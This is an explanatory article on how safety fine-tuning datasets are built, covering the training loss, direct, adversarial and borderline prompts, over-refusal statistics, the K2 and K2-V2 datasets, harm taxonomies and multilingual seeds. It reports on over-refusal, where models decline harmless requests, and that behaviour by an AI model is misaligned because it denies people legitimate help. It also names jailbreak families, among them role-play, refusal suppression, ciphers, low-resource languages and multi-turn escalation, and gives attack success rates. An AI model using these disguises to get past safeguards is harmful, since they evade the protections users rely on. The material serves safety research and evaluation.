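# How safety fine-tuning datasets are built: seed prompts, model-generated prompts and outsourced annotators

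## What safety fine-tuning data is

Safety fine-tuning data consists of example requests, each paired with the answer a developer wants. Developers use it to train a language model to handle requests that are harmful or sensitive, or that only look that way. It is part of the larger set of examples used to turn a raw language model into an assistant.

### From pretrained model to assistant

A language model is first pretrained on a very large amount of text. At each position in the text, training adjusts the model's parameters so that it better predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The resulting model continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce three more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. It also has no particular tendency to decline requests, even for instructions for a fraud, because those instructions are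 a plausible continuation of the request. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes next-token prediction as largely unrelated to whether a model is helpful, honest or safe.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the next step. The developer continues training the model on a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with a target response for the model to imitate. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained its open model of that name through pretraining, then SFT, then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's choices between answers to adjust the model further. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) still describes SFT as the step that produces the starting model for RLHF.

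The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, fits on one line. For a prompt $x$ and a target response $y$ of $n$ tokens it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to a token. In words: take each token of the target response, look up how probable the model found it given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response, take the logarithm, add these up and change the sign. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the unexpected tokens dominate. In a refusal these tend to come at the very start. Once "I can't help with" is in place, the rest follows fairly easily.

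Touvron and colleagues set the loss to zero on the prompt's tokens, so training on a request for a scam email teaches the model to respond to the request rather than generate it.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the training set as the union of ordinary examples and safety examples. Citing earlier work, it reports that making around 5% of the training set refusals is enough for a model to respond safely to around 95% of harmful prompts.

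The formula doesn't measure harm, so if the target response is bad, the model learns to imitate it. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a safety dataset of 262,000 examples. The researchers found that some answers in an existing open training mix began with a refusal but then complied. They removed every refusal from that mix before adding their own.

### One record

An invented record might look like this.

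| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt | Write an email that looks as if it came from our landlord, telling my flatmate he has to be out by Friday. |
| Harm category | Fraud and impersonation |
| Prompt type | Direct harmful |
| Target response | I won't write this in your landlord's name, because your flatmate might act on it as if it were real. If sharing the flat has stopped working, I can help you write to him yourself, or explain how notice periods usually work. |

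Only the prompt and the target response enter the loss above. The harm category comes from a harm taxonomy, the list of harms the dataset is meant to cover, and lets the developer count the examples for each harm. Whoever writes the response uses the prompt type to know whether to decline or help. When a model writes the responses, as in the K2 dataset, its instructions can include the harm category and the prompt type.

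Labels sometimes determine which loss is used in training. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) gave every row one of four prompt labels. Rows with a harmful label trained the model to refuse, using the ordinary SFT loss. Rows with a benign label used a loss that penalises the model for drifting from its behaviour before safety training. A harmful prompt mislabelled as benign would therefore train the model to keep responding to it as it did before.

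### Three kinds of prompt

A direct harmful prompt asks openly for something harmful, as the landlord email request does. An adversarial prompt disguises the request, for example by asking for a scene in a play in which a character reads the landlord email aloud, word for word. The model should still decline to write the forgery, because the email would work just as well copied out of a script.

A borderline prompt is harmless but resembles a harmful one. A common example is "how to kill a Python process", which asks how to stop a running program. Touvron and colleagues used a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the example of a user who wants to steal the spotlight from a friend. The target response to a borderline prompt is a useful answer. The resemblance can also lie mostly in the prompt's form rather than its words. WildJailbreak contains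 harmless requests wrapped in the role-play and hypothetical framings typical of jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safety training). *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes turning such prompts into training examples by sampling four answers from the model and keeping one that is not a refusal.

Publications use the term "adversarial" differently. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* applies it to openly harmful requests as well as disguised ones, so its counts of adversarial prompts cannot be compared directly with WildJailbreak's.

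*WildTeaming at Scale* contains the most direct test of what a model gets wrong when one kind of data is missing. It fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 ordinary examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak, then measured how often harmful requests succeeded and how often the model refused harmless ones.

| Safety data in the training mix | Direct harmful requests that succeeded | Adversarial requests that succeeded | Harmless jailbreak lookalikes refused |
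| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Undisguised prompts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak-style prompts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |

The model trained without adversarial prompts refused direct requests but complied with disguised ones more than half the time. Perhaps more surprisingly, a model trained only on jailbreak-style prompts complied with a fifth of the direct requests. The adversarial test prompts came from the same generator as the training prompts, which favors the models trained on them. On human-written jailbreak templates from another source, the gap was smaller but still large: attacks succeeded 14.0% of the time against the model trained on all prompt types and 43.7% of the time against the one trained only on undisguised prompts.

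### Over-refusal

The last row of the table shows over-refusal, also called false refusal, in which the model declines a request it could have answered safely. Definitions differ a little. Touvron and colleagues count refusals of legitimate prompts because of irrelevant safety concerns, but not refusals for lack of ability, such as declining to join a video call. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* counts any unhelpful refusal where a plausible safe response exists, which could include refusals of some prompts that are not entirely innocent.

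False refusals are rare in ordinary use. Touvron and colleagues found them on about 0.05% of their general helpfulness prompts, and far more often on 210 borderline prompts they had collected to test for them.

How much over-refusal a dataset causes depends heavily on what it contains besides refusals. López-Ávila and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model only on refusals of manipulative political requests. Unsafe answers on three broad safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but refusals on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts with dangerous-sounding wording, rose from 2% to 74%. The WildJailbreak model whose safety data contained only harmful prompts refused 10.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, against 8.8% for the model trained on all prompt types. Its training data also included 300,000 ordinary examples, which probably explain part of why it refused far fewer safe prompts than López-Ávila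 and colleagues' model. Ordinary examples don't always keep over-refusal low, though. Lu and colleagues mixed 1,000 refused harmful prompts into 20,000 ordinary examples, and their model still refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

Lu and colleagues' explanation is that training on a prompt $x$ with a refusal raises the probability of a refusal on another prompt $x'$ roughly in proportion to a similarity $K(x', x)$, which measures how much a training update on $x$ also shifts the model's output on $x'$. They estimated this for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between harmful prompts and lookalikes stayed high throughout training, so learning to refuse the harmful prompts also made the model more likely to refuse the lookalikes. The samples are small, but the explanation fits the refusal rates on the two groups,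 which rose together. Even for an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% during training.

Borderline prompts with helpful answers make a model refuse less. López-Ávila and colleagues had a model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones on the same topic. Adding just under 5,000 of these to the training data cut refusals of similar held-out harmless prompts from 32.94% to 4.16%, but it also cut refusals of the matching harmful prompts from 91.88% to 87.72%. Lu and colleagues saw a weaker effect when they added XSTest's 250 safe prompts to their own mix. One of their models went from answering 66% of XSTest to 74%, a modest gain given that it had trained on those prompts.

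### Data that looks similar

Safety SFT data is easy to confuse with three other kinds of dataset, because all of them contain harmful prompts.

Preference data pairs a prompt with two or more responses and a judgement of which is better. Developers use it to train a reward model, which scores answers during RLHF, or to directly train a model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. In the work on Llama 2, annotators wrote a prompt, compared two model responses and marked how strongly they preferred one. In 35% of the safety comparisons that Touvron and colleagues collected, both responses were unsafe, so even the preferred one would be a bad target for SFT. *WildTeaming at Scale* suggests that this problem explains why a model fine-tuned on a mix of public safety data, much of it "preferred" responses from preference datasets, complied with 66.0% of direct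 harmful requests, compared with 59.1% when no safety data was used.

Training data for a moderation classifier pairs each text with a label rather than an answer to imitate. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes two classifiers that use different labels. One was trained on 2,640 pairs of unsafe prompts and model responses, which people had labeled as fulfilling or refusing the request. The other, a version of Meta's Llama Guard, sorts content by type of hazard. A response can pass one and fail the other, for instance if it complies with a harmful request but contains nothing dangerous.

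A test benchmark pairs each prompt with a rule for scoring the model's response. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) uses "refusal benchmarks" for sets of harmful questions where the only safe response is to refuse. The widely used HarmBench has 400 prompts and, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), scores responses by whether the model complied or refused. The prompts work as a test only if the model has not trained on them.

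In practice, researchers reuse prompts across all four. AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, was created to test attacks on models. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) reports training a safety classifier on all 520, with an equal number of safe prompts from ChatGPT. The K2 developers put AdvBench examples inside some of their training prompts and also reported a score on AdvBench. Lu and colleagues disclosed that they used XSTest for both training and testing. They also reported results on four other over-refusal tests that they had not trained on. A good score on a reused prompt may only show that the model has memorised how to respond to that prompt.

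Researchers usually remove training prompts that overlap with the test prompts. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), for example, took harmful training prompts from AdvBench and three other collections after removing any that might appear in its tests. How well this works depends on what counts as overlap, because a check for exact matches misses paraphrases. *HARC* (2026) found no exact prompts shared between one of its training sets and its attack tests, but acknowledged that the topics overlapped.

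### Who does the work, and in what order

The developer, the company or laboratory that trains the model, first writes a harm taxonomy and a safety policy, the rules for what counts as harmful and how the model should respond. In-house experts then write seed prompts, and a generator model (a language model instructed to produce data) turns each one into many variants, including adversarial and borderline ones. Annotators, often recruited and managed by an outside company called a vendor, write more prompts, correct the generated ones and attach labels. Next, annotators or a model write the target responses. Reviewers check the results, often with an LLM judge (a language model that grades text in place of a person), and remove duplicates and faulty records. Finally, the developer mixes the remaining data with ordinary SFT data, trains the model and tests it on benchmarks. Many projects don't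 involve all of these parties. For the SFT data in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model wrote the responses to harmful prompts, and the researchers deleted empty or malformed ones and audited a sample from each harm category. For Llama 2, trained annotators wrote both the prompts and the responses, and Meta revised their guidelines as new risks appeared.

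## The K2 safety dataset, step by step

LLM360 is an open-source project that releases the data, code and intermediate versions of its language models along with the finished models. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes K2, the project's 65-billion-parameter model, and gives counts for most of the steps in building its safety data.

The K2 team started from a chat model that already had a little safety training. Its fine-tuning data consisted of about 4.3 million general examples, 1,839 examples from Do-Not-Answer (a set of risky questions), and 571 on cultural matters. These figures come from a table; the text gives 2,700 for the Do-Not-Answer examples. The model often complied with disguised harmful requests, so the team built a much larger safety dataset.

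### Direct harmful prompts

The team first built a harm taxonomy by expanding the one from Do-Not-Answer, which has six main types of risk and 60 categories, to eight types and more than 120 categories. The additions covered region-specific harms, sensitive topics and cybersecurity.

Six annotators then wrote about 1,200 seed prompts to fit these categories, or about 200 each and roughly ten per category. Liu and colleagues call the annotators experts, but the only qualification they mention is a bachelor's degree.

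Next, the six guided an outsourced team of 54 people, who used language models to help produce another 50,000 prompts. That averages about 42 new prompts per seed and about 930 per outsourced annotator. The developers don't say whether each new prompt grew out of a particular seed, which language models the team used, how much of the generated text people changed, or how long the work took. At thirty seconds a prompt, an annotator would finish 930 in one working day and would mostly be approving a model's drafts. At ten minutes a prompt, the work would take about four weeks, and the annotator could be writing most of the text.

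The team also added prompts from nine open datasets. The largest are ForbiddenQuestions, with 107,250 prompts that test whether a model breaks OpenAI's usage policy, and a dialogue safety collection with 90,000. Together the nine contain 413,084 entries, about eight times as many as the seeds and outsourced prompts combined. This comparison is rough because an entry is a single prompt in some datasets and a whole conversation in others, and the team may not have used every entry.

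These datasets were made for different purposes. BBQ tests for social bias with multiple-choice questions, ToxicChat tests moderation systems, and one of the two Anthropic datasets pairs each user prompt with several model answers. Adding them brings in many topics and styles with little work, but also prompts that don't fit neatly into the new taxonomy, and Liu and colleagues don't explain how they assigned harm categories to them.

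| Part of the dataset | Produced by | Reported size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed prompts | Six expert annotators | About 1,200 |
| Further direct harmful prompts | 54 outsourced annotators using language models | About 50,000 |
| Open datasets | Nine earlier projects | 413,084 entries, if used whole |
| Adversarial prompts | Known attack methods, varied by a language model | Not reported |
| Borderline prompts | Annotators | 33,893 |
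| Near-duplicates removed | Automatic filter | 19,391 |
| Final dataset | | Not reported |

### Adversarial prompts

To make adversarial prompts, the team wrapped direct requests in published jailbreak methods. The text mentions eight methods, but the table lists eleven. Some exploit a language model's tendency to continue a pattern, for instance by placing examples of compliance before the real request. Others use its tendency to follow instructions, such as playing a character or avoiding the usual wording of a refusal. A third group puts the request into a form that safety training may have covered poorly, such as a cipher, a different tense or one of 21 languages with relatively little training data.

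A published jailbreak is usually a fixed template with a slot for the request. A model that sees the same template thousands of times, always followed by a refusal, can learn to recognise little more than the template. The developers therefore had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reword parts of the prompts. It lengthened or shortened passages, rearranged sentences, added or removed adjectives and adverbs, and changed the formality or tense. For some methods, a language model wrote a new scene or character to suit each request. For one role-play method, the team instead picked 50 existing templates by hand.

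These techniques disguise a request without changing what it asks for, so a thousand disguised versions of one fraud request add nothing to the range of harms covered. They may still be useful, since the WildJailbreak experiments showed that a model trained only on undisguised prompts remains vulnerable to disguised ones. Liu and colleagues don't report how many adversarial prompts they made, so the proportion of these prompts in the dataset is unknown.

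### Borderline prompts

Annotators wrote 33,893 borderline prompts, about two for every three direct harmful prompts made for K2. They were instructed to make each prompt resemble a harmful one in keywords or structure but be entirely safe to answer. They could keep the resemblance by using hypothetical scenarios or changing the context. The team skipped harmful prompts that had no suitable harmless counterpart.

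How much a model learns from such a prompt depends on how closely it resembles the harmful original. "How to kill a Python process", which Liu and colleagues also use, keeps an alarming word but changes what it refers to. Their other example turns a prompt about self-harm into one about general well-being. A model is unlikely to refuse a question about general well-being anyway, so training on it probably does little to correct over-refusal. The developers don't say how many of the 33,893 prompts closely resemble harmful ones, and they don't mention checking whether the baseline model refused any of them.

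### Duplicates and answers

The team then removed 19,391 near-duplicate entries. A small model converted each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the team treated entries whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.9 as duplicates.

The share of prompts the filter removed depends on which prompts it ran on. The seeds, outsourced prompts and borderline prompts total about 85,000. If the filter had run on those alone, it would have removed 23% of them, which would suggest that the outsourced team and its language models produced many repetitive prompts. Including the nine open datasets in full lowers the share to about 4%, and including the adversarial prompts would lower it further.

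Filtering this kind of data by similarity risks removing useful examples. A good borderline prompt is supposed to look like a harmful one, so the two may well have similar embeddings. If the team compared entries across prompt types, the filter could have deleted some of the most useful pairs. Two jailbreaks built on the same long template could also count as duplicates even though they contain different requests. Liu and colleagues don't report what kinds of entries the filter removed.

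A GPT model (the version isn't given) wrote the target responses. It received a long safety system prompt, meaning instructions placed before the conversation, and metadata giving each entry's type of risk and whether the prompt was direct, adversarial or borderline. The metadata indicated whether to decline or help. The developers call this "system prompt distillation" because K2 learns from answers that GPT wrote while following the safety instructions.

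This means the GPT model doesn't have to infer whether a prompt is a disguised attack or a harmless lookalike. But a wrong label can produce a wrong answer. If an annotator labelled a harmful prompt "borderline", the metadata pushed the GPT model towards answering it. The developers don't describe any human check of the finished answers.

Conversations required an extra step because many in the open datasets contain other models' answers, some of which are unsafe. The team cut each conversation at every response, so a conversation with three responses became three entries, and replaced the last response in each entry with a new one from GPT.

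### Results

Liu and colleagues used 17 test sets to compare the model before and after safety fine-tuning. The average share of safe responses rose from 51.50% to 77.48%. The table gives eight of the individual results.

| Test set | Content | Before | After | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MITRE | Requests for help with cyberattacks | 3.20% | 57.30% | +54.10 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests of many kinds | 20.50% | 63.50% | +43.00 |
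| SPMisconceptions | False beliefs about security and privacy | 40.98% | 76.23% | +35.25 |
| AdvBench | Openly harmful requests | 52.12% | 81.73% | +29.61 |
| I_controversial | Requests on controversial topics | 47.50% | 70.00% | +22.50 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Risky questions | 67.94% | 87.65% | +19.71 |
| PromptInjection | Attempts to extract protected information | 54.58% | 56.57% | +1.99 |
| I_physical_safety_safe | Harmless requests about physical safety | 96.00% | 97.00% | +1.00 |

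The average gives every test set the same weight, so I_controversial's 40 prompts count as much as MITRE's 1,000. I_controversial's gain of 22.5 points amounts to only nine more safe answers.

The largest gain was on MITRE, where the model's score started close to zero. After fine-tuning, it still gave unsafe answers to more than 40% of the cyberattack requests and more than a third of the HarmBench prompts.

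PromptInjection improved least among the tests of unsafe behaviour. In one of its examples, the system prompt contains a password that the model must not share, and the user asks for step-by-step help logging in. This request is a problem only because it conflicts with an earlier instruction, and a dataset organised around harmful topics gives the model little practice with such conflicts. The K2 training data did include a method called prompt injection, but there the term meant using a separator to smuggle in a harmful request after a harmless exchange.

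Six of the test sets use jailbreaks. Four of them rely on methods that also appear in the training data: translation, personas, suppressed refusals and the hand-picked role-play templates. The average on those four rose from 57.6% to 89.8%. The other two use methods missing from the training list, and their average rose from 45.2% to 69.0%. The training seems to have carried over to unfamiliar methods, though not completely. This is weak evidence, because there are only two such methods and one may be harder than the other.

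Some of the training data also overlaps with the tests. K2's training prompts include AdvBench examples. Do-Not-Answer supplied examples for the baseline, and the team also paired its prompts with the 50 role-play templates. In a closing passage on risks, Liu and colleagues name MITRE among the datasets that the fine-tuning process "incorporates". MITRE is missing from their detailed account of the training data, so they may have been loosely including the evaluation data. If they meant it literally, the largest gain in the table came on a test with at least some of its prompts in the training data.

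The one benign test set provides very little evidence about over-refusal. It has 100 prompts, and the score rose from 96 to 97. The baseline had almost no room to improve, and nothing indicates that the prompts were chosen to look dangerous. It also isn't clear that the score measures refusals, because the results table is described as showing the percentage of safe responses, and a needless refusal is arguably safe. The result rules out a large rise in unsafe answers to these prompts, but it doesn't show whether the 33,893 borderline prompts worked. XSTest, whose safe prompts sound dangerous, would have been a much better test.

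### What the comparison cannot separate

The "before" and "after" models differed in more than safety data. IFM's *K2 Chat*, the model card from the Institute of Foundation Models, gives the same safety scores but attributes them to two successive releases. The later one, from October 2024, also added function calling (the ability to use outside software tools) and was better at mathematics and coding. Between the two releases, the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 60.7% to 77.10%. Some of this general improvement may also have raised the safety scores, especially on SPMisconceptions, where a good answer requires knowing the facts.

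The earlier release may also have had far more safety training than the K2 report suggests. IFM lists almost 100 million tokens of "Safety & Alignment Data" for it, or roughly 200,000 examples at an average of about 500 tokens per prompt-reply pair. The 2,410 baseline examples that Liu and colleagues list contain only about 221,000 tokens. The two accounts conflict, and both contradict the "w/o Safety" label on the column of baseline scores.

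The earlier data would have been hard to check. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Stage 2 Dataset Table Looks Incorrect, Copied from K2-Chat*, a user asked where to find the data. A developer replied that part of it came from Do-Not-Answer and that the team might not be able to release its additional UAE culture data soon.

The larger gap concerns the human work. Liu and colleagues don't report how often annotators agreed with one another, or the error rates for the prompts, the labels and the GPT answers. They also don't report what the annotators earned or which person or model judged the test responses. They ran no ablation, an experiment that removes one component and retrains the model to see what changes, so readers can't tell how much of the 25.98-point gain came from the experts' 1,200 seeds, the outsourced prompts, the open datasets, the adversarial prompts or the GPT answers.

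Reporting more about annotators need not take much work. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which trains safety classifiers, also used six annotators, all students with a bachelor's degree and coursework in natural language processing. Its appendix gives their ages, regions of origin and average workload of about 320 prompts. All six first labelled the same 30 prompts, and the researchers finalised the guidelines after seeing which cases were difficult. Each annotator then labelled a separate share of the data, so this pilot was the main chance to compare their judgements. The pilot was small, but K2's developers report nothing comparable.

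*LLM-jp* (2024) describes a basic test of hand-collected data. The Japanese project gathered safety questions from its own members and contracted annotators, then compared models fine-tuned with and without the resulting dataset. The models fine-tuned with it gave fewer answers that violated safety and more that were acceptable, and they did no worse on ordinary tasks. This is evidence that the dataset as a whole helps, but it doesn't show that questions written by people are better than generated ones. Testing that would require two datasets of similar size and coverage, with the same kind of answers.

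### K2-V2 drops the annotation team

The project released its next base model, with 70 billion parameters, in December 2025 and used a much simpler method to build the safety data. According to *K2-V2* (2025), the developers took their seed questions from four existing datasets: AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer, Forbidden Questions and the multilingual Aya Red-Teaming. They then produced variants with PyRIT, an automated tool for testing AI systems with attacks. Some variants encoded, translated or oddly capitalised the text, and others put a known jailbreak before the question. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, wrote most of the answers in the fine-tuning data. *K2-V2* mentions no new expert seeds, outsourced team or borderline prompts.

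Across 72 test sets, the new model gave the desired response 86.41% of the time. In most categories of harmful request, more than 95% of its responses were safe. Its low scores came mainly from jailbreaks, which made up more than half of the test sets where it scored below 80%, and from over-refusal. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look risky, it scored 0.11 out of 1, giving a suitable answer to only about one in nine prompts. The developers confirmed by hand that it was reacting to superficial cues in the wording. It scored 0.41 on the harmless lookalikes in Do-Not-Answer.

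K2-V2's score of 86.41% shows that a developer can get a high rate of refusals on harmful requests without commissioning new prompts from people. Comparing it with K2's 77.48% doesn't show that the annotation team was unnecessary, or how K2-V2 would have scored with such prompts. The scores come from different collections of tests, and the K2-V2 collection rewards helpful answers to harmless prompts as well as refusals of harmful ones. K2-V2 also had far more pretraining, about 12 trillion tokens against 1.4 trillion, and learned from a different model's answers.

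The over-refusal results are more suggestive. The K2-V2 developers used Do-Not-Answer's risky questions as seeds and described nothing to balance them, and the model then refused many harmless questions that resembled them, as Lu and colleagues' account of similar prompts would predict. But the developers didn't train a second version with borderline prompts added. Nobody reported an OR-Bench score for the original K2 either, so its 33,893 borderline prompts may or may not have prevented the same problem.

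## Seed prompts and the harms they cover

A seed prompt is a prompt that an expert writes or chooses as the starting point for many others. Its wording alone doesn't show that it is a seed, because that depends on how it is used. K2's six annotators wrote about 1,200 seed prompts, and the K2-V2 developers took theirs from existing datasets.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses "seed prompt" for the original hazardous request and "attack prompt" for the version that a jailbreak method has transformed. An attack template is not a seed, because it contains text for disguising a request and an empty slot to put one in, but no request. The benchmark's definition covers only harmful requests, but safety training also needs harmless seeds, such as "how to kill a Python process", from which a developer can make more borderline prompts.

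A benchmark item, such as one of AdvBench's requests, becomes a seed when a developer generates training prompts from it. A logged user message can also become a seed, but only after someone has selected it and decided which harm it represents.

Some requests are harmful only when certain people make them. *Benchmarking Llama2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT for Factuality, Toxicity, Bias and Propensity*, by Nadeau, Kroutikov and colleagues at the data company Innodata (2024), gives the example of a user who asks how to cause an explosion with products A, B and C. A professional chemist might reasonably ask this, but a maths assistant for schoolchildren shouldn't answer it. The prompt in the paper first tells the model that it is a school maths assistant and should decline inappropriate questions, so the seed includes both the request and its setting. If a developer stores only the request, two reviewers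 can label it differently without either being wrong, and every variant of it will have the same ambiguity.

Whether a prompt is labelled harmful can also depend on the law. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse datasets for red teaming (testing a model by attacking it). One, who was working abroad, struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking weed were harmful, because the law at home was different.

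In other cases no single message is harmful. A user can begin with innocent questions and reach the harmful one gradually. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents 801 Arabic test prompts, 46% of which belong to attacks that escalate step by step or switch abruptly from an unrelated topic. The seed for such an attack has to be the whole conversation or a description of what the user is trying to obtain. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, 19 of whom didn't face this difficulty because they worked on single messages.

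### From policy to grid

A safety policy states rules, such as "do not help users deceive people for money". This rule is too broad to hand to a writer, who might produce fifty requests for phishing emails and cover no other scams. The team therefore divides the rule into categories and makes a grid that pairs each category with the types of prompt it needs. Two rows might look like this (the examples are invented).

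| Category | Direct harmful | Borderline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impersonation | Write an email in my landlord's name telling my flatmate to move out. | Write a letter in Count Dracula's name inviting my flatmate to a Halloween party. |
| Fake charities | Write an appeal for a flood charity that doesn't exist, with my bank details. | Write an appeal for our school's flood fund, with the school's bank details. |

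Adversarial prompts also need a column, but developers often fill it by disguising the direct requests, so it may not need separate seeds. Each additional language requires another copy of the grid. With 120 categories, two columns of seeds and ten languages, there are 2,400 cells, and ten seeds per cell would mean 24,000 seeds.

Nadeau and colleagues built a database of every combination of domain, task and type of harm. Four domains, five tasks and five types of harm make 100 combinations, and their writers produced 5,000 prompts, about 50 for each. But every type of harm has subtypes and every domain has its own kinds of document, so they estimated that complete coverage would take about 100,000 prompts, twenty times what they had. Gaps of this size are one reason developers use a language model to generate more prompts from their seeds.

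Few teams write their list of categories from scratch. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built a taxonomy of 44 categories by merging those of ten earlier datasets. They split up broad headings such as "illegal activities", partly because laws differ between countries and change over time. Hate speech, for example, can be a crime in Germany but often has constitutional protection in the United States. GPT-4 then sorted the prompts from the earlier datasets into the new categories and put anything that didn't fit under "Others". Four of the researchers read everything in "Others" and added or divided categories where necessary. They repeated this until all four agreed that the taxonomy needed no more changes.

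The sorting also showed that the earlier datasets covered harms unevenly. Fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes each had nearly three times as many prompts as self-harm. Xie and colleagues corrected this by collecting ten prompts for each category, 440 in all. ASAS, the Arabic test set, has a respectable number of prompts overall but few for some combinations of harm and attack. It has eight harm categories and eight types of attack, but only 4.2% of its prompts concern suicide and self-harm, or about four for each type of attack.

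### Harms that never enter the grid

A language model that rewrites seeds varies their wording and details, but it is unlikely to introduce a harm that none of the seeds contain. The usual check, counting prompts per category, won't reveal the omission because the missing harm isn't one of the categories. Tests that follow the same taxonomy will also miss it, so the scores will look good. K2's small gain on PromptInjection, which tests conflicts between instructions rather than harmful topics, may be due to such an omission.

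A model may still handle some harms that are missing from its data, since safety training carries over to similar requests. To learn how far it carries over, someone has to notice that a harm is missing and the developer has to write test prompts for it. The "Others" category that Xie and colleagues used helps reveal missing harms, but only those that appear somewhere in the ten earlier datasets, because it is used to sort prompts from those datasets.

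Definitions of harm pass from one dataset to the next, as Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found when they interviewed 22 practitioners. Ten reused existing datasets, some because little else was available and some because they wanted results comparable with earlier papers. They mostly accepted the harm categories that came with the data. Some also filtered prompts with an automatic classifier and so adopted its definition of harm. One practitioner considered a dataset representative because it had examples for every category in a published taxonomy, but that is true only if the taxonomy is complete.

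When practitioners chose for themselves, their reasons were often personal. One concentrated on illegal acts because they seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench after disagreeing with their labels. A team working on social stigmas gathered them from papers and by asking people, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. One practitioner instead started with real conversations and grouped them into six types of risk. This can reveal harms that nobody had listed in advance, though it still depends on how the researcher interprets each conversation.

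Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also found that practitioners rarely considered who would use the model or for what. They judged risk for people in general, not separately for groups such as children or older adults. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, although one said that only a professional can judge whether instructions for making a poison gas are accurate. Of the 22 interviewees, 15 were PhD students and only three came from industry. Large developers employ policy staff and subject experts, so their practice may be better than these interviews suggest.

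### Translated and local seeds

Translating an English dataset quickly gives a developer prompts in another language, but it adds no new categories. For *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) combined translated prompts with locally written ones. They machine-translated Do-Not-Answer and parts of another English safety dataset into Indonesian, then checked 100 samples. The Do-Not-Answer prompts mentioned people and institutions that meant little in Indonesia, and the prompts from the other dataset read badly. A native speaker therefore edited the translations, for example replacing social security numbers with Indonesia's national identity number and the name DeShawn with Slamet.

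The English taxonomy lacked some harms, and editing couldn't add them, so the team created a region-specific area with seven types of harm. These include disputed episodes of Indonesian history, insults to local religions and misuse of Pancasila, the state's founding ideology. The team wrote 321 prompts for this area by hand and expanded them to 1,042 with the help of a language model.

Azmi and colleagues then fine-tuned Sailor2, a Southeast Asian model with 8 billion parameters, on 2,014 of the general and region-specific prompts with safe answers. The number of unsafe answers to the 123 region-specific test prompts in formal Indonesian fell from 57 to 11. This doesn't show how much the local seeds contributed, because the team didn't train a version without them. They also drew the training and test prompts from the same pool, so the two sets may contain variants of the same handwritten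 seed.

In the same study, all the training examples were in formal Indonesian, yet unsafe answers also fell from 196 to 45 out of 500 in Javanese and from 178 to 45 in Sundanese. A developer may not need a full set of seed prompts for every language in a group of related ones.

Native speakers wrote all 5,717 prompts in *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) in Kazakh first, in the style of a child or teenager. Two of the 11 categories, school pressure and family, have no counterpart in the three English-centred taxonomies that the team compared. Many prompts ask for help rather than for anything harmful. The published example for self-harm asks whom the writer can talk to about wanting to hurt themselves, and the one for racism asks whether "go back to your country" is racist. GPT-4o refused only 8.8% of the racism prompts. Zaghouani and colleagues interpret this as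 a sign of weak safeguards, but refusing a question like the published one would be a mistake. In a training set, prompts like these would need helpful answers, and whoever writes them couldn't tell that from a category label such as "self-harm" or "racist content".

In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) compared translated and local prompts on the same models. They took 100 harmful English prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and translated them into seven African languages without changing the content. For another version, native speakers moved each prompt into an African setting before translation. The team also had people in Nigeria write 343 new prompts. The table shows how often four of the models complied, with the African figures averaged over the seven languages.

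| Model | Language | Original content | Adapted to Africa | Newly written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | English | 3.0% | 23.0% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o | African languages | 15.0% | 28.1% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | English | 1.0% | 7.0% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | African languages | 2.9% | 11.4% | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | English | 2.0% | 11.0% | 19.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | African languages | 4.4% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
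| DeepSeek-3.2 | English | 0.0% | 12.0% | 22.2% |
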